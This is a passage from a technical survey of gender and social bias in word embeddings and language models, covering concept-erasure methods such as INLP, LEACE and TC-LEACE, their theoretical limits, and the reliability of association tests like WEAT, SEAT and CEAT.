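Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* that the remaining groups may not all be bias, since they could reflect other relations that happen to coincide with gender stereotypes, such as types of occupation. The middle coordinate in the example could stand for working with people and the last one for working with machines. Word vectors should distinguish these kinds of work, whoever does them. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both strongly male in the vectors but are related for reasons other than gender.

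The words in the clustering test partly support this reply. The most female words in word2vec include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male include "rookie" and "training_camp". These would probably fall into separate groups by subject alone. The female words also include "mums", which is gendered by definition and should not have been on the word list.

One way to separate the two explanations is to change gender in the training text without changing the subject matter. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) did this in *It's All in the Name* by swapping gendered words such as "man" and "woman" in a random half of the documents. They also swapped first names, pairing 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that were similarly common and similarly gender-specific. A text about a nurse still mentions hospitals and patients after the swap, but the nurse may now have a man's name.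 In vectors trained on the altered text, the formerly biased words were much less clustered by gender, with a purity score 49 percent lower on average across two corpora. None of the other methods they tried, including hard debiasing, reduced the clusters in this way.

The swap preserves subject matter, so subject matter alone can't explain the clusters. But 49 percent isn't the share of the clustering due to gender, because the purity score isn't a percentage of words and the swap misses gendered cues that are neither names nor on the word list. How much of the remaining clustering reflects legitimate meaning is still an open question.

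Projection can leave stereotypes in place and also damage valid associations. According to *OSCaR* (2020), it unnecessarily weakens the association of "pregnant" with "female" and "mother".

### Removing more than one component

If removing one direction isn't enough, one could remove several. In a small study, Kresin and colleagues nearly eliminated direct bias by removing the first component of the gendered offsets, but WEAT scores didn't show a similar drop. When they removed the components one at a time, only the first had more than a negligible effect on direct bias, and none had a strong effect on WEAT scores.

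The direct bias result is nearly true by construction, since the first component is the gender direction used to measure direct bias. The WEAT result is more informative because it suggests that the associations are spread over many dimensions. Removing more components generally left words with fewer of their original nearest neighbours, and the study found no number of components that was best for all three sets of vectors.

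The gender component might also be curved, and a method that removes straight directions would then miss part of it. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, built a non-linear version of hard debiasing and tried it with five kinds of curve. It did no better than the linear version on WEAT, professions or indirect bias. They conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias. But both versions derive the gender component from the same kind of word pairs, so both could miss stereotypes that those pairs don't reveal.

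### Whether the remaining information affects a program

Dawkins tested whether the hidden associations affect a coreference system, using sentences without gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, which fits a stereotype about women. In "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful", it refers to the doctor. There were 4,096 sentences of each kind. The gap is how much better the system did on the stereotyped sentences. The other column gives the gap on sentences with "he" or "she".

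| Vectors | Gap with "he" or "she", points | Gap with "they", points |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 2.3 | 18.3 |

Both methods greatly reduced the bias involving gendered pronouns but did little or nothing about the other kind, much as Gonen and Goldberg had feared. But recoverable gender information doesn't predict the second gap well. Iterative projection, which keeps removing directions until a linear classifier fails, lowered that classifier's accuracy to 52.9 percent, but the gap grew to 22.4 points. Dawkins also tried training the coreference system on extra text with the gendered words swapped. This cut the gap to 2.4 points with GN-GloVe but widened it to 27.0 with hard-debiased GloVe.

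The system also used contextual vectors from ELMo, which nobody had debiased, so some of the stereotypes may have come from those vectors. But the system that reached 2.4 points used the same ELMo vectors, so they didn't make a large gap unavoidable.

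## Erasing a concept so that no linear classifier can find it

Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier to show that hard debiasing leaves gender information in the vectors. A year later, in *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), including Gonen and Goldberg, aimed to produce vectors that pass this kind of test. They call vectors guarded against a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class can predict an attribute from them better than by always guessing the most common label, and linearly guarded if this holds for all linear classifiers.

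This criterion is harder to satisfy by accident than a zero projection onto one gender direction, because it covers every direction. It applies only to linear classifiers, so meeting it does not show whether a neural network could still find the concept.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The method in the 2020 paper, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds the directions to remove by training classifiers.

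1. Label the words. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 most male and 7,500 most female words in GloVe by their projection onto he–she, plus 7,500 neutral ones.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. For two classes, it has a single weight vector w.
3. Subtract from every word vector its component along w. This classifier is now useless, because its score is the same for all words.
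4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, subtract again, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, since the vectors no longer vary in those directions. With the weight vectors scaled to length 1, the n rounds therefore combine into one projection:

$$P=I-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iw_i^{\top}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and each term under the sum removes one direction.

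Hard debiasing deletes the he–she direction, while INLP uses that direction only to label words by gender and then removes whatever predicts those labels. After ten rounds of INLP, which removed ten directions, a linear classifier identified a word's gender correctly 54.4 percent of the time. When the ten directions removed were instead the offsets of the ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, the figure was 80.7 percent.

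After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, which is chance level for two classes of equal size. But a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so a team that had tried only that classifier would have concluded that the information was gone.

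Ravfogel and colleagues also reran the other tests from *Lipstick on a Pig*. The overlap between k-means clusters and the gender labels fell from 100 percent to 0.31 percent, and none of the three WEAT associations with first names remained significant (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). In the neighbour test, the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. They note that the remaining correlation may partly reflect subject matter, since "chemist" belongs near other scientific professions.

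### One projection on the class means

Thirty-five rounds remove many directions, some of which may have nothing to do with gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argue that INLP needs so many rounds because of the classifier it uses, a linear support vector machine. This classifier places its boundary according to the words closest to that boundary, so its weight vector can poorly reflect how most words in the two classes differ. The next classifier then finds the difference that remains.

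Their alternative, mean projection, averages the male words and the female words and removes the one direction that connects the two averages. This lowered linear accuracy to 50.6 percent in one step, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach that level. The neural network still recovered gender with 81.6 percent accuracy, and the neighbour correlation was 0.745. Mean projection thus passes and fails the same tests as INLP, but it does much less damage to the embeddings. Of the 120 nearest neighbours checked, three for each of 40 random words, mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43.

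INLP reduced the WEAT scores further than mean projection did, and it raised agreement with human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, compared with 0.385 for mean projection. To test whether INLP did better because it removed subtler traces of gender, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. Agreement with the ratings rose to 0.478 on average, and the WEAT scores fell to about the level that INLP had reached. INLP's additional gains therefore seem to come from having fewer dimensions. Random projections alone didn't lower the WEAT scores, so the initial mean projection to remove gender was still necessary.

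### Equal means and linear guardedness

Mean projection succeeds in one step because vectors are linearly guarded if and only if all classes have the same mean vector, as Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*. "Better than guessing" is measured here by a classifier's average loss, the penalty for inaccurate predictions. The proof covers every convex loss, meaning any loss for which the average penalty for several scores is never below the penalty for their average.

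If the class means are equal, a constant guess does at least as well as any linear classifier. Replacing every vector with the mean of its class can't raise a linear classifier's average loss, because the loss is convex. But after the replacement all the vectors are at the same point, so the classifier gives them all the same score, which amounts to a constant guess.

The other half of the proof is short for two classes and the usual log loss. Let z be 1 or 0 depending on the class, and let p be the share of examples with z = 1. The classifier predicts the probability σ(a·x + b). The slope of its average loss with respect to a is

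$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(a\cdot x+b)-z)\,x\big]$$

The best constant guess has a = 0 and always predicts p. The slope of the loss with respect to a is then p(μ − μ₁), where μ is the mean of all vectors and μ₁ is the mean of class 1. If the two means differ, a small step from a = 0 in the direction μ₁ − μ lowers the loss, so a linear classifier beats the constant guess. Linear guardedness therefore requires μ₁ = μ, which implies that the other class has the same mean.

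A linear classifier can still label most words correctly even when it is guaranteed to do no better than a constant guess on log loss. Suppose ten male words lie on a line, nine of them at 1 and one at −9, and ten female words all lie at 0. Both means are 0, so the guarantee holds, yet the rule "male if above 0.5" is right for 19 of the 20 words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had warned that outliers of this kind can spoil mean projection, though in their GloVe data accuracy fell to chance.

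### The smallest change that equalises the means

For two classes, a linear map makes the means equal exactly when it sends their difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, to zero. Many maps do this, including mean projection. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least on average.

Let ẑ(x) be the least-squares linear prediction of z from x, shifted so that its average is zero.

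1. Call the subtracted part s(x). It must have the same covariance with z as x does, because otherwise some covariance would be left over and the means would still differ.
2. The errors of a least-squares prediction are uncorrelated with every linear function of x. The covariance of s(x) with z is therefore the same as its covariance with ẑ.
3. This determines the part of s(x) that is proportional to ẑ. Anything beyond that part would be uncorrelated with ẑ and would only make the change larger.

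The smallest possible change therefore gives

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,\hat z)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat z)}\,\hat z(x)$$

In other words, LEACE predicts each coordinate from the best linear guess of gender and keeps the remainder. The argument works coordinate by coordinate, so the same map is also the best one if some coordinates count more than others. The published formula covers any number of classes:

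$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W(x-\mu)$$

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects the rescaled vectors onto the directions correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

With two classes, mean projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of δ, the difference between the class means, but they choose the multiple differently. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 1, and δ = (1, 1). Mean projection subtracts (x₁ + x₂)/2 times δ, for an average squared change of 2.5. LEACE subtracts (0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) times δ, for an average squared change of 1.6. LEACE gives more weight to the second coordinate because the classes differ more there relative to the overall spread.

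### Results in language models

Much of the later work uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Belrose and colleagues took BERT's last hidden state for each biography and erased gender with LEACE. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, then did no better than chance at predicting gender, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. In an earlier test on the same dataset, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in succession, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

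Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept. If deleting the concept from the model's hidden states makes its predictions worse, the model was presumably relying on it. This works only if the eraser deletes nothing else. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. Predictions worsened most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is easier to trust because LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360 and still hadn't brought a classifier down to chance.

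They then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models, which they call concept scrubbing. Erasing at one layer changes the hidden states in all later layers, so they started at the first layer and fitted each eraser to the states produced after the earlier erasures. The table shows how badly the models then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL is an earlier linear method that ignores correlations between coordinates.

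| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no harm, which supports the conclusion that the models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. But erasing part of speech made Pythia 12B worse than a formula that ignores context. Losing the difference between nouns and verbs shouldn't do that much damage, so some of it probably came from giving the later layers hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

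### What disappears along with gender

The four made-up occupations show that linear guardedness can erase the differences between occupations along with gender. After the gender coordinate is removed, nurse (0.9, 0.1) and receptionist (0.8, 0.2) have a mean of (0.85, 0.15), while engineer (0.1, 0.9) and mechanic (0.2, 0.8) have a mean of (0.15, 0.85). The difference between the means points along (1, −1), and removing that direction moves all four words to (0.5, 0.5).

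No classifier of any kind can now recover the old gender labels or tell a nurse from a mechanic, because the direction between the class means also separated kinds of work. LEACE gives the same result, since these four points vary only in that direction. Real vectors have hundreds of other coordinates in which nurses and mechanics differ, so erasure removes only part of the distinction between them. The loss is greater when the erased concept overlaps more with the information worth keeping.

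Ravfogel and colleagues measured this with tweets labelled happy or sad and written in either African American or Standard American English. When the two dialects were equally common among happy tweets, erasing dialect lowered accuracy on sentiment from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. The classifier must have reached 84 percent partly by using dialect as a shortcut. But 67 percent is well below the 75 percent reached on the balanced data, which suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment itself.

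One response is to specify which information the erasure should preserve. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege et al., 2025) introduced SPLINCE, which makes the smallest change to the vectors that achieves linear guardedness and preserves their covariance with a task label such as profession. When profession and gender were strongly correlated, SPLINCE tended to preserve accuracy on professions better than the earlier methods.

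SPLINCE can't help with the four occupations, because it works only when the directions to erase and to keep aren't parallel. Its advantage also depends on how people use the vectors afterwards. For a two-valued concept, SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction and differ only in how they arrange what is left, so an unregularised linear model trained from scratch on the resulting vectors makes the same predictions with either method.

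### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

Two classes can have the same mean and still differ in other ways. In the earlier example, where the classes differ only in the sign of the product of a vector's two coordinates, both means are (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged. To stop every classifier, the vectors must have the same distribution in each class, which makes them statistically independent of the concept.

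Linear erasure can also be applied after mapping the vectors into a space with many more coordinates, including products of the old ones. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this stops classifiers that are linear in that space, but a classifier that uses other combinations of the coordinates may still find the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect vectors from every possible classifier without destroying them, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form.

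Methods that aim at independence have nonetheless come close to it in tests. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that makes the distributions of the classes coincide, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. Their best version, cascaded LEOPARD, first applies a form of LEACE. They tested it on a GloVe dataset of male, female and neutral words, much like the one used to test INLP, against FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that pass the vectors through a trained neural network.

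| | Gender recovered by a neural network, percent | Neighbours kept | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 125 dimensions | 51.8 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

"Neighbours kept" is the average overlap between the nearer half of all words before and after erasure, so random vectors would score 0.50. LEOPARD passes the test that INLP and mean projection failed, but it keeps only 125 dimensions, while mean projection removes one or two directions. It also degraded word similarity, though less than the other two methods did.

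### The most that perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives an upper limit, in bits, on how much information about a vector can survive when a concept is erased from it. Let X be the original vector, A the concept and Z the erased vector, which a program computes from X alone. I(Z; X) is the information that Z gives about X, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

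1. Z depends on A only through X, so learning A in addition to X adds nothing about Z. Therefore I(Z; X) = I(Z; X, A).
2. The right-hand side splits into I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A).
3. Perfect erasure means that I(Z; A) = 0, which leaves I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A).
4. No vector can give more information about X than there is uncertainty about it, so

$$I(Z;X)\le H(X\mid A)$$

Identifying one of four equally likely occupations takes two bits. One of those bits is whether the occupation belongs to the female or the male group, so a perfect eraser can keep at most one bit. Linear erasure kept none, since all four words ended up at the same point. A program could keep one bit by giving nurse and engineer one code and receptionist and mechanic another. This code doesn't reveal the group, but it is hard to think of a use for it, because it only distinguishes the more strongly gendered occupation in each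 group from the less strongly gendered one and still doesn't separate nurses from engineers. The limit therefore applies to the amount of information kept, whether or not that information is useful.

The pairing works because both groups contain two equally likely words. In general, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues expect a method to reach the limit only if the groups have matching lists of probabilities. If they don't, perfect erasure is still possible, but it loses more information, and the best method is not yet known. The theory also assumes a finite set of vectors, each belonging to a single group. That suits a table of word vectors better than hidden states, which can take infinitely many values.

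In simulations, their method reached the limit when the groups matched. INLP and LEACE kept much of the original information but leaked the concept, while FaRM and KRaM removed the concept but also most of the other information. On GloVe, their method leaked less about gender than any of these four and kept about as much information as FaRM and KRaM.

### Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder

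Akbari and colleagues wanted to measure how much is lost at each stage of erasure, not only at the end. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks that gradually reshape the vectors. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is based on correlations between smooth functions of the vector and smooth functions of the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, the HSIC is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent. Each network lowers the HSIC between the new vectors and gender while keeping it high between the new vectors and the old ones. If profession labels are available, the network can also preserve the vectors' dependence on profession.

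On BERT's hidden states, the best earlier methods still left gender accuracy 8 points above chance, while Obliviator brought several kinds of non-linear classifier close to chance. Erasing gender also reduced accuracy on professions, by an amount that depended heavily on the model that produced the vectors. The loss was large for BERT and GPT-2 and smaller for Llama. It was only mild with hidden states from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and access to profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession, not only how the two are related in the world.

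Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the price further with a simpler design, published in October 2026. An encoder e turns the vector x into an erased vector, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from the erased vector and the concept c:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|x-d(e(x),c)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),c)$$

The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the erased vector doesn't need to contain it for the reconstruction to succeed. The second term penalises any gender information the encoder leaves in, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

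After Simai and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations without using profession labels, a classifier recovered gender about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on professions was about 74 percent. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept about 61 percent with profession labels and 56 percent without them. For Llama, accuracy on professions was about 81 percent, compared with 66 to 74 percent for Obliviator, but gender accuracy was also higher, at about 63 percent.

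The method guarantees that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the concept, no classifier can recover the concept, and the erased vector contains as much information about x as the 2025 limit allows. Training only approximates these two conditions. The guarantee also assumes that each vector combines the concept with a second factor that is independent of it and contains everything worth keeping. This assumption fails in the four-occupation example, where the kind of work predicts the gender label perfectly. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if the concept and the second factor are entangled, no method can fully erase the concept and fully preserve the other factor. In their simulations, small departures from independence did correspondingly little harm.

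### Leakage within a profession or a diagnosis

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that guardedness is a property of a whole dataset, so even if no linear classifier can predict gender across all the biographies, one may succeed among nurses alone. To address this, they trained the classifier in each round on a single, randomly chosen profession. In November 2026, He, Li and colleagues published *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which proves that guarding a concept across the whole dataset conflicts with guarding it within each class of the task (here, each profession) whenever the task and the concept are associated.

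Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and engineers, and that three quarters of the nurses and one quarter of the engineers are women. If a linear score computed from the erased vectors carries no information about gender within a profession, its average is the same for female and male nurses, say a, and for female and male engineers, say b. Its average is then ¾a + ¼b over all women and ¼a + ¾b over all men. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, which is possible only if a = b, in which case the score no longer separates nurses from engineers.

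An eraser that keeps the professions apart must therefore leave a difference between women and men within them. With the following averages, for example, women and men both score 0.75 overall, and nurses score 1 point higher than engineers of the same gender:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1 | 1.5 |
| Engineers | 0 | 0.5 |

Anyone who knows a person's profession can use this score to guess their gender, even if the original vectors had contained no such difference.

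The conflict also arises with methods other than LEACE. SPLINCE deliberately preserves the link with the task, so it must leave a difference within at least one group. Full independence doesn't avoid the conflict either, because it implies equal means. Even if Obliviator completely erased gender from the DeepSeek vectors, anyone who knew the profession could still learn something about gender from them, because profession remains readable and is associated with gender.

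He and colleagues propose changing the goal. Their method, TC-LEACE, equalises the class means within each task group but keeps what can be inferred about the concept from the task itself. For the nurses and engineers, it would allow women to score higher on average because more of them are nurses, but not because they are women. It therefore deliberately does not achieve linear guardedness over the whole dataset.

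They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using vectors from an image model. The classifier had to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. The figures below are the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. The tube figures compare only patients with the same diagnosis.

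| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE passed the usual check, since a linear classifier for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it. Over all patients, the strongest attack on new data scored 0.804, below the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone, so that comparison didn't reveal the leak either. The leak showed only when patients with the same diagnosis were compared. TC-LEACE leaked about as much on new patients but did far less damage to the diagnosis. TC-LEACE's linear guarantee applies to the data used for fitting, where its within-group scores were 0.502 and 0.483, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE. The fit was less exact for new patients, partly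 because only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

In tests on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones, the benefit appeared only where the two attributes were strongly associated. Over all pairs, the reduction in damage to the task wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The results also confirmed that linear guardedness gives little protection against other classifiers. After LEACE, the average score for recovering the hidden attribute on new images was 0.54 to 0.55 for linear classifiers and 0.86 to 0.90 for neural networks, depending on the image model.

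The last column of the table below assumes that the task and the concept are associated and that a linear classifier can still perform the task. "Passes" means that the concept can't be recovered much better than by chance.

| Method | Linear classifier, all data | Neural network, all data | Linear classifier within a task group |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, trained on all groups together | passes | fails | fails |
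| Mean projection | passes | fails | fails |
| LEACE | passes | fails | fails |
| SPLINCE | passes | no guarantee | fails |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | passes | passes on GloVe | fails if erasure is complete |
| Obliviator | passes | passes on BERT | fails if erasure is complete |
| Conditional autoencoder | passes on BERT | passes on BERT, less clearly on Llama | fails if erasure is complete |
| TC-LEACE | fails by design | fails | passes on the data used for fitting |

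## Measuring and reducing bias in contextual models

A classifier can predict a person's gender from BERT's hidden states, but that doesn't measure how stereotyped the model is. WEAT measures stereotypes, but it needs one vector per word, so anyone applying it to a contextual model first has to choose sentences to put the words in.

### Sentence templates

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put the words from the original tests into sentences with almost no other content, such as "This is Katie." and "Adam is there." They applied WEAT's formula to one vector per sentence and called the method the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). To get each sentence's vector, they averaged the token vectors for GloVe and ELMo, used the last token's vector for GPT, and used the vector of the marker token that opens every text for BERT.

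These are the effect sizes for three associations, with the words alone and in sentences:

| Association | Input | GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | words | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | sentences | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | words | 1.41 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
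| | sentences | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | sentences | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The contextual models appear much less biased than GloVe, but a low SEAT score for careers may mean only that the test doesn't work on these models. People write about flowers more warmly than about insects, so a working test should detect that association. With single words, SEAT found no significant association of this kind in ELMo, GPT or BERT. May and colleagues stress that SEAT can detect bias but can't establish its absence.

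Tests that should have agreed also gave different results. One compares mathematics with arts and another science with arts, using lists of the same size. In the sentence versions, GloVe had a p-value of 0.00001 on both. BERT had 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, while GPT had 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. For ELMo, three versions of the test on European American and African American names gave p-values of 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. The version with the lowest p-value had the shortest word lists, which should have made an effect harder to detect.

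May and colleagues conclude that the words in a list don't form a coherent group in these models. They suggest this may be because the templates carry more meaning than intended or because cosine is a poor measure of similarity for these vectors. The second explanation fits Ethayarajh's finding that even two random words have a cosine close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2.

Researchers found the same problems when they used the hidden state of the word itself. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) reports 92 association tests, 21 of them on combinations such as race and gender. Of those 21, 71 percent showed significant bias in one version of BERT, 38 percent in another, and 10 percent in ELMo. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that SEAT scores for BERT change erratically when the templates contain more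 context.

### Samples of real sentences

In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2020), Guo and Caliskan objected to measuring bias with a small set of fixed sentences. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) uses sentences that people actually wrote.

1. For each word in the test, collect a large sample of sentences that contain it, and compute its hidden state in each one. Guo and Caliskan used 10,000 random sentences from Reddit comments.
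2. Draw one hidden state per word and calculate the WEAT effect size.
3. Repeat the draw many times, which gives a distribution of effect sizes ES₁, ES₂ and so on.
4. Combine them into a weighted average:

$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\text{ES}_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\tau^2}$$

Each draw is weighted by 1/(V_i + τ²), where V_i is the variance within draw i and τ² is the variance between draws, so noisier draws count for less. Suppose one draw has an effect size of 1.2 and a total variance of 0.5, and another has an effect size of −0.3 and a total variance of 0.25. Their weights are 2 and 4, and the combined effect size is (2.4 − 1.2)/6 = 0.2.

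The survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes CEAT as more robust than its predecessors because it covers many contexts. Averaging over contexts makes the score less sensitive to any one sentence, but in the example the average hides two effects with opposite signs, so the distribution of effects is more informative than the combined score.

The score depends on the corpus as well as the model. If Reddit users often write "she" near "nurse", the hidden state of "nurse" will reflect this. Orgad and colleagues applied CEAT to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). Only one of their word lists revealed a bias, with a combined effect size close to 0.5.

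### The static tests applied to ELMo

Basta and colleagues took the tests that Gonen and Goldberg had used on debiased word vectors and applied them to ELMo. Clustering needs one vector per word, so they picked a random sentence for each word and repeated the experiment ten times with new sentences. The table compares their averages with the earlier results for word2vec.

| Measure | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | ELMo |
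|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias of professions | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Clustering, percent correct | 99.9 | 92.5 | 70.1 |
| Classifier, percent correct | 98.3 | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Neighbours of professions, correlation | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.89 |

The first three rows suggest less bias than in word2vec, and the last suggests more. Basta and colleagues see an overall tendency towards less bias but say they can't draw a clear conclusion.

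Some of the differences come from how bias was measured. Two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025 in ELMo's 1,024 dimensions, compared with 0.05 in word2vec's 300, so a drop from 0.08 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. Low clustering accuracy is also weak evidence of low bias, as it was for debiased word vectors. The neighbour scores aren't strictly comparable, because Basta and colleagues searched only other professions for neighbours, whereas Gonen and Goldberg searched a general vocabulary.

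The classifier gives the clearest evidence that the contextual model retained the words' original gender associations. It identified them about 86 percent of the time, even though each word's vector came from a single random sentence.

### Predicting bias in applications

Researchers had used WEAT scores to judge debiasing methods, assuming that less bias in the vectors would mean less bias in the programs that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this, and they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

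1. Train word2vec or fastText vectors and calculate their WEAT effect sizes.
2. Make the vectors more biased or less biased. One method removes up to 5 percent of the training text, for example sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper". The other moves the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart.
3. Train a program on the vectors, either for coreference or for detecting hate speech in tweets.
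4. Measure how much the program's performance differs between groups, in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and in recall (the share of real cases it finds).
5. Calculate the correlation between the WEAT scores and these gaps across all the versions.

They avoided projection debiasing because it leaves a word's neighbours in place, so they expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing the program.

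Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, no correlation between WEAT scores and task bias held in all conditions. The best result was a moderate positive correlation for English coreference with word2vec. A link was most likely there because the coreference sentences and the WEAT lists both use career words. With fastText, the same task showed no significant correlation. For English hate speech, WEAT scores and recall gaps correlated positively when the team had moved the vectors and negatively when it had altered the text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation in any condition.

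Two hate speech detectors could have opposite biases even before any changes to their word vectors. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested only static embeddings and only programs that classify text. They argue that a contextual model, which has more layers and splits words into pieces, is unlikely to show a clearer link, but they didn't test one. The Spanish results also had fewer data points.

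*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), a re-analysis, defends the vector measures by pointing out that the WEAT lists and the applications had not measured the same bias. It took the words for WEAT from the application test sets instead, and found moderate to high correlations for coreference but still little or none for hate speech. It advises against using WEAT as a substitute for the coreference test, because vectors with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

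*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence in a language model. Orgad and colleagues had reported a strong correlation between an internal measure of gender bias and bias in applications, using the same dataset for both. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when *Choose Your Lenses* calculated the internal measure on a different dataset.

Association scores can predict some biases in an application if the words or sentences tested closely match those the application handles. This makes the scores less useful as a general warning, because anyone with suitable test data can usually test the application directly.

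### Asking a chat model for associations

The companies behind the best-known chat models don't publish the models' hidden states, so outsiders can test only what the models write. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to work with written answers alone. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

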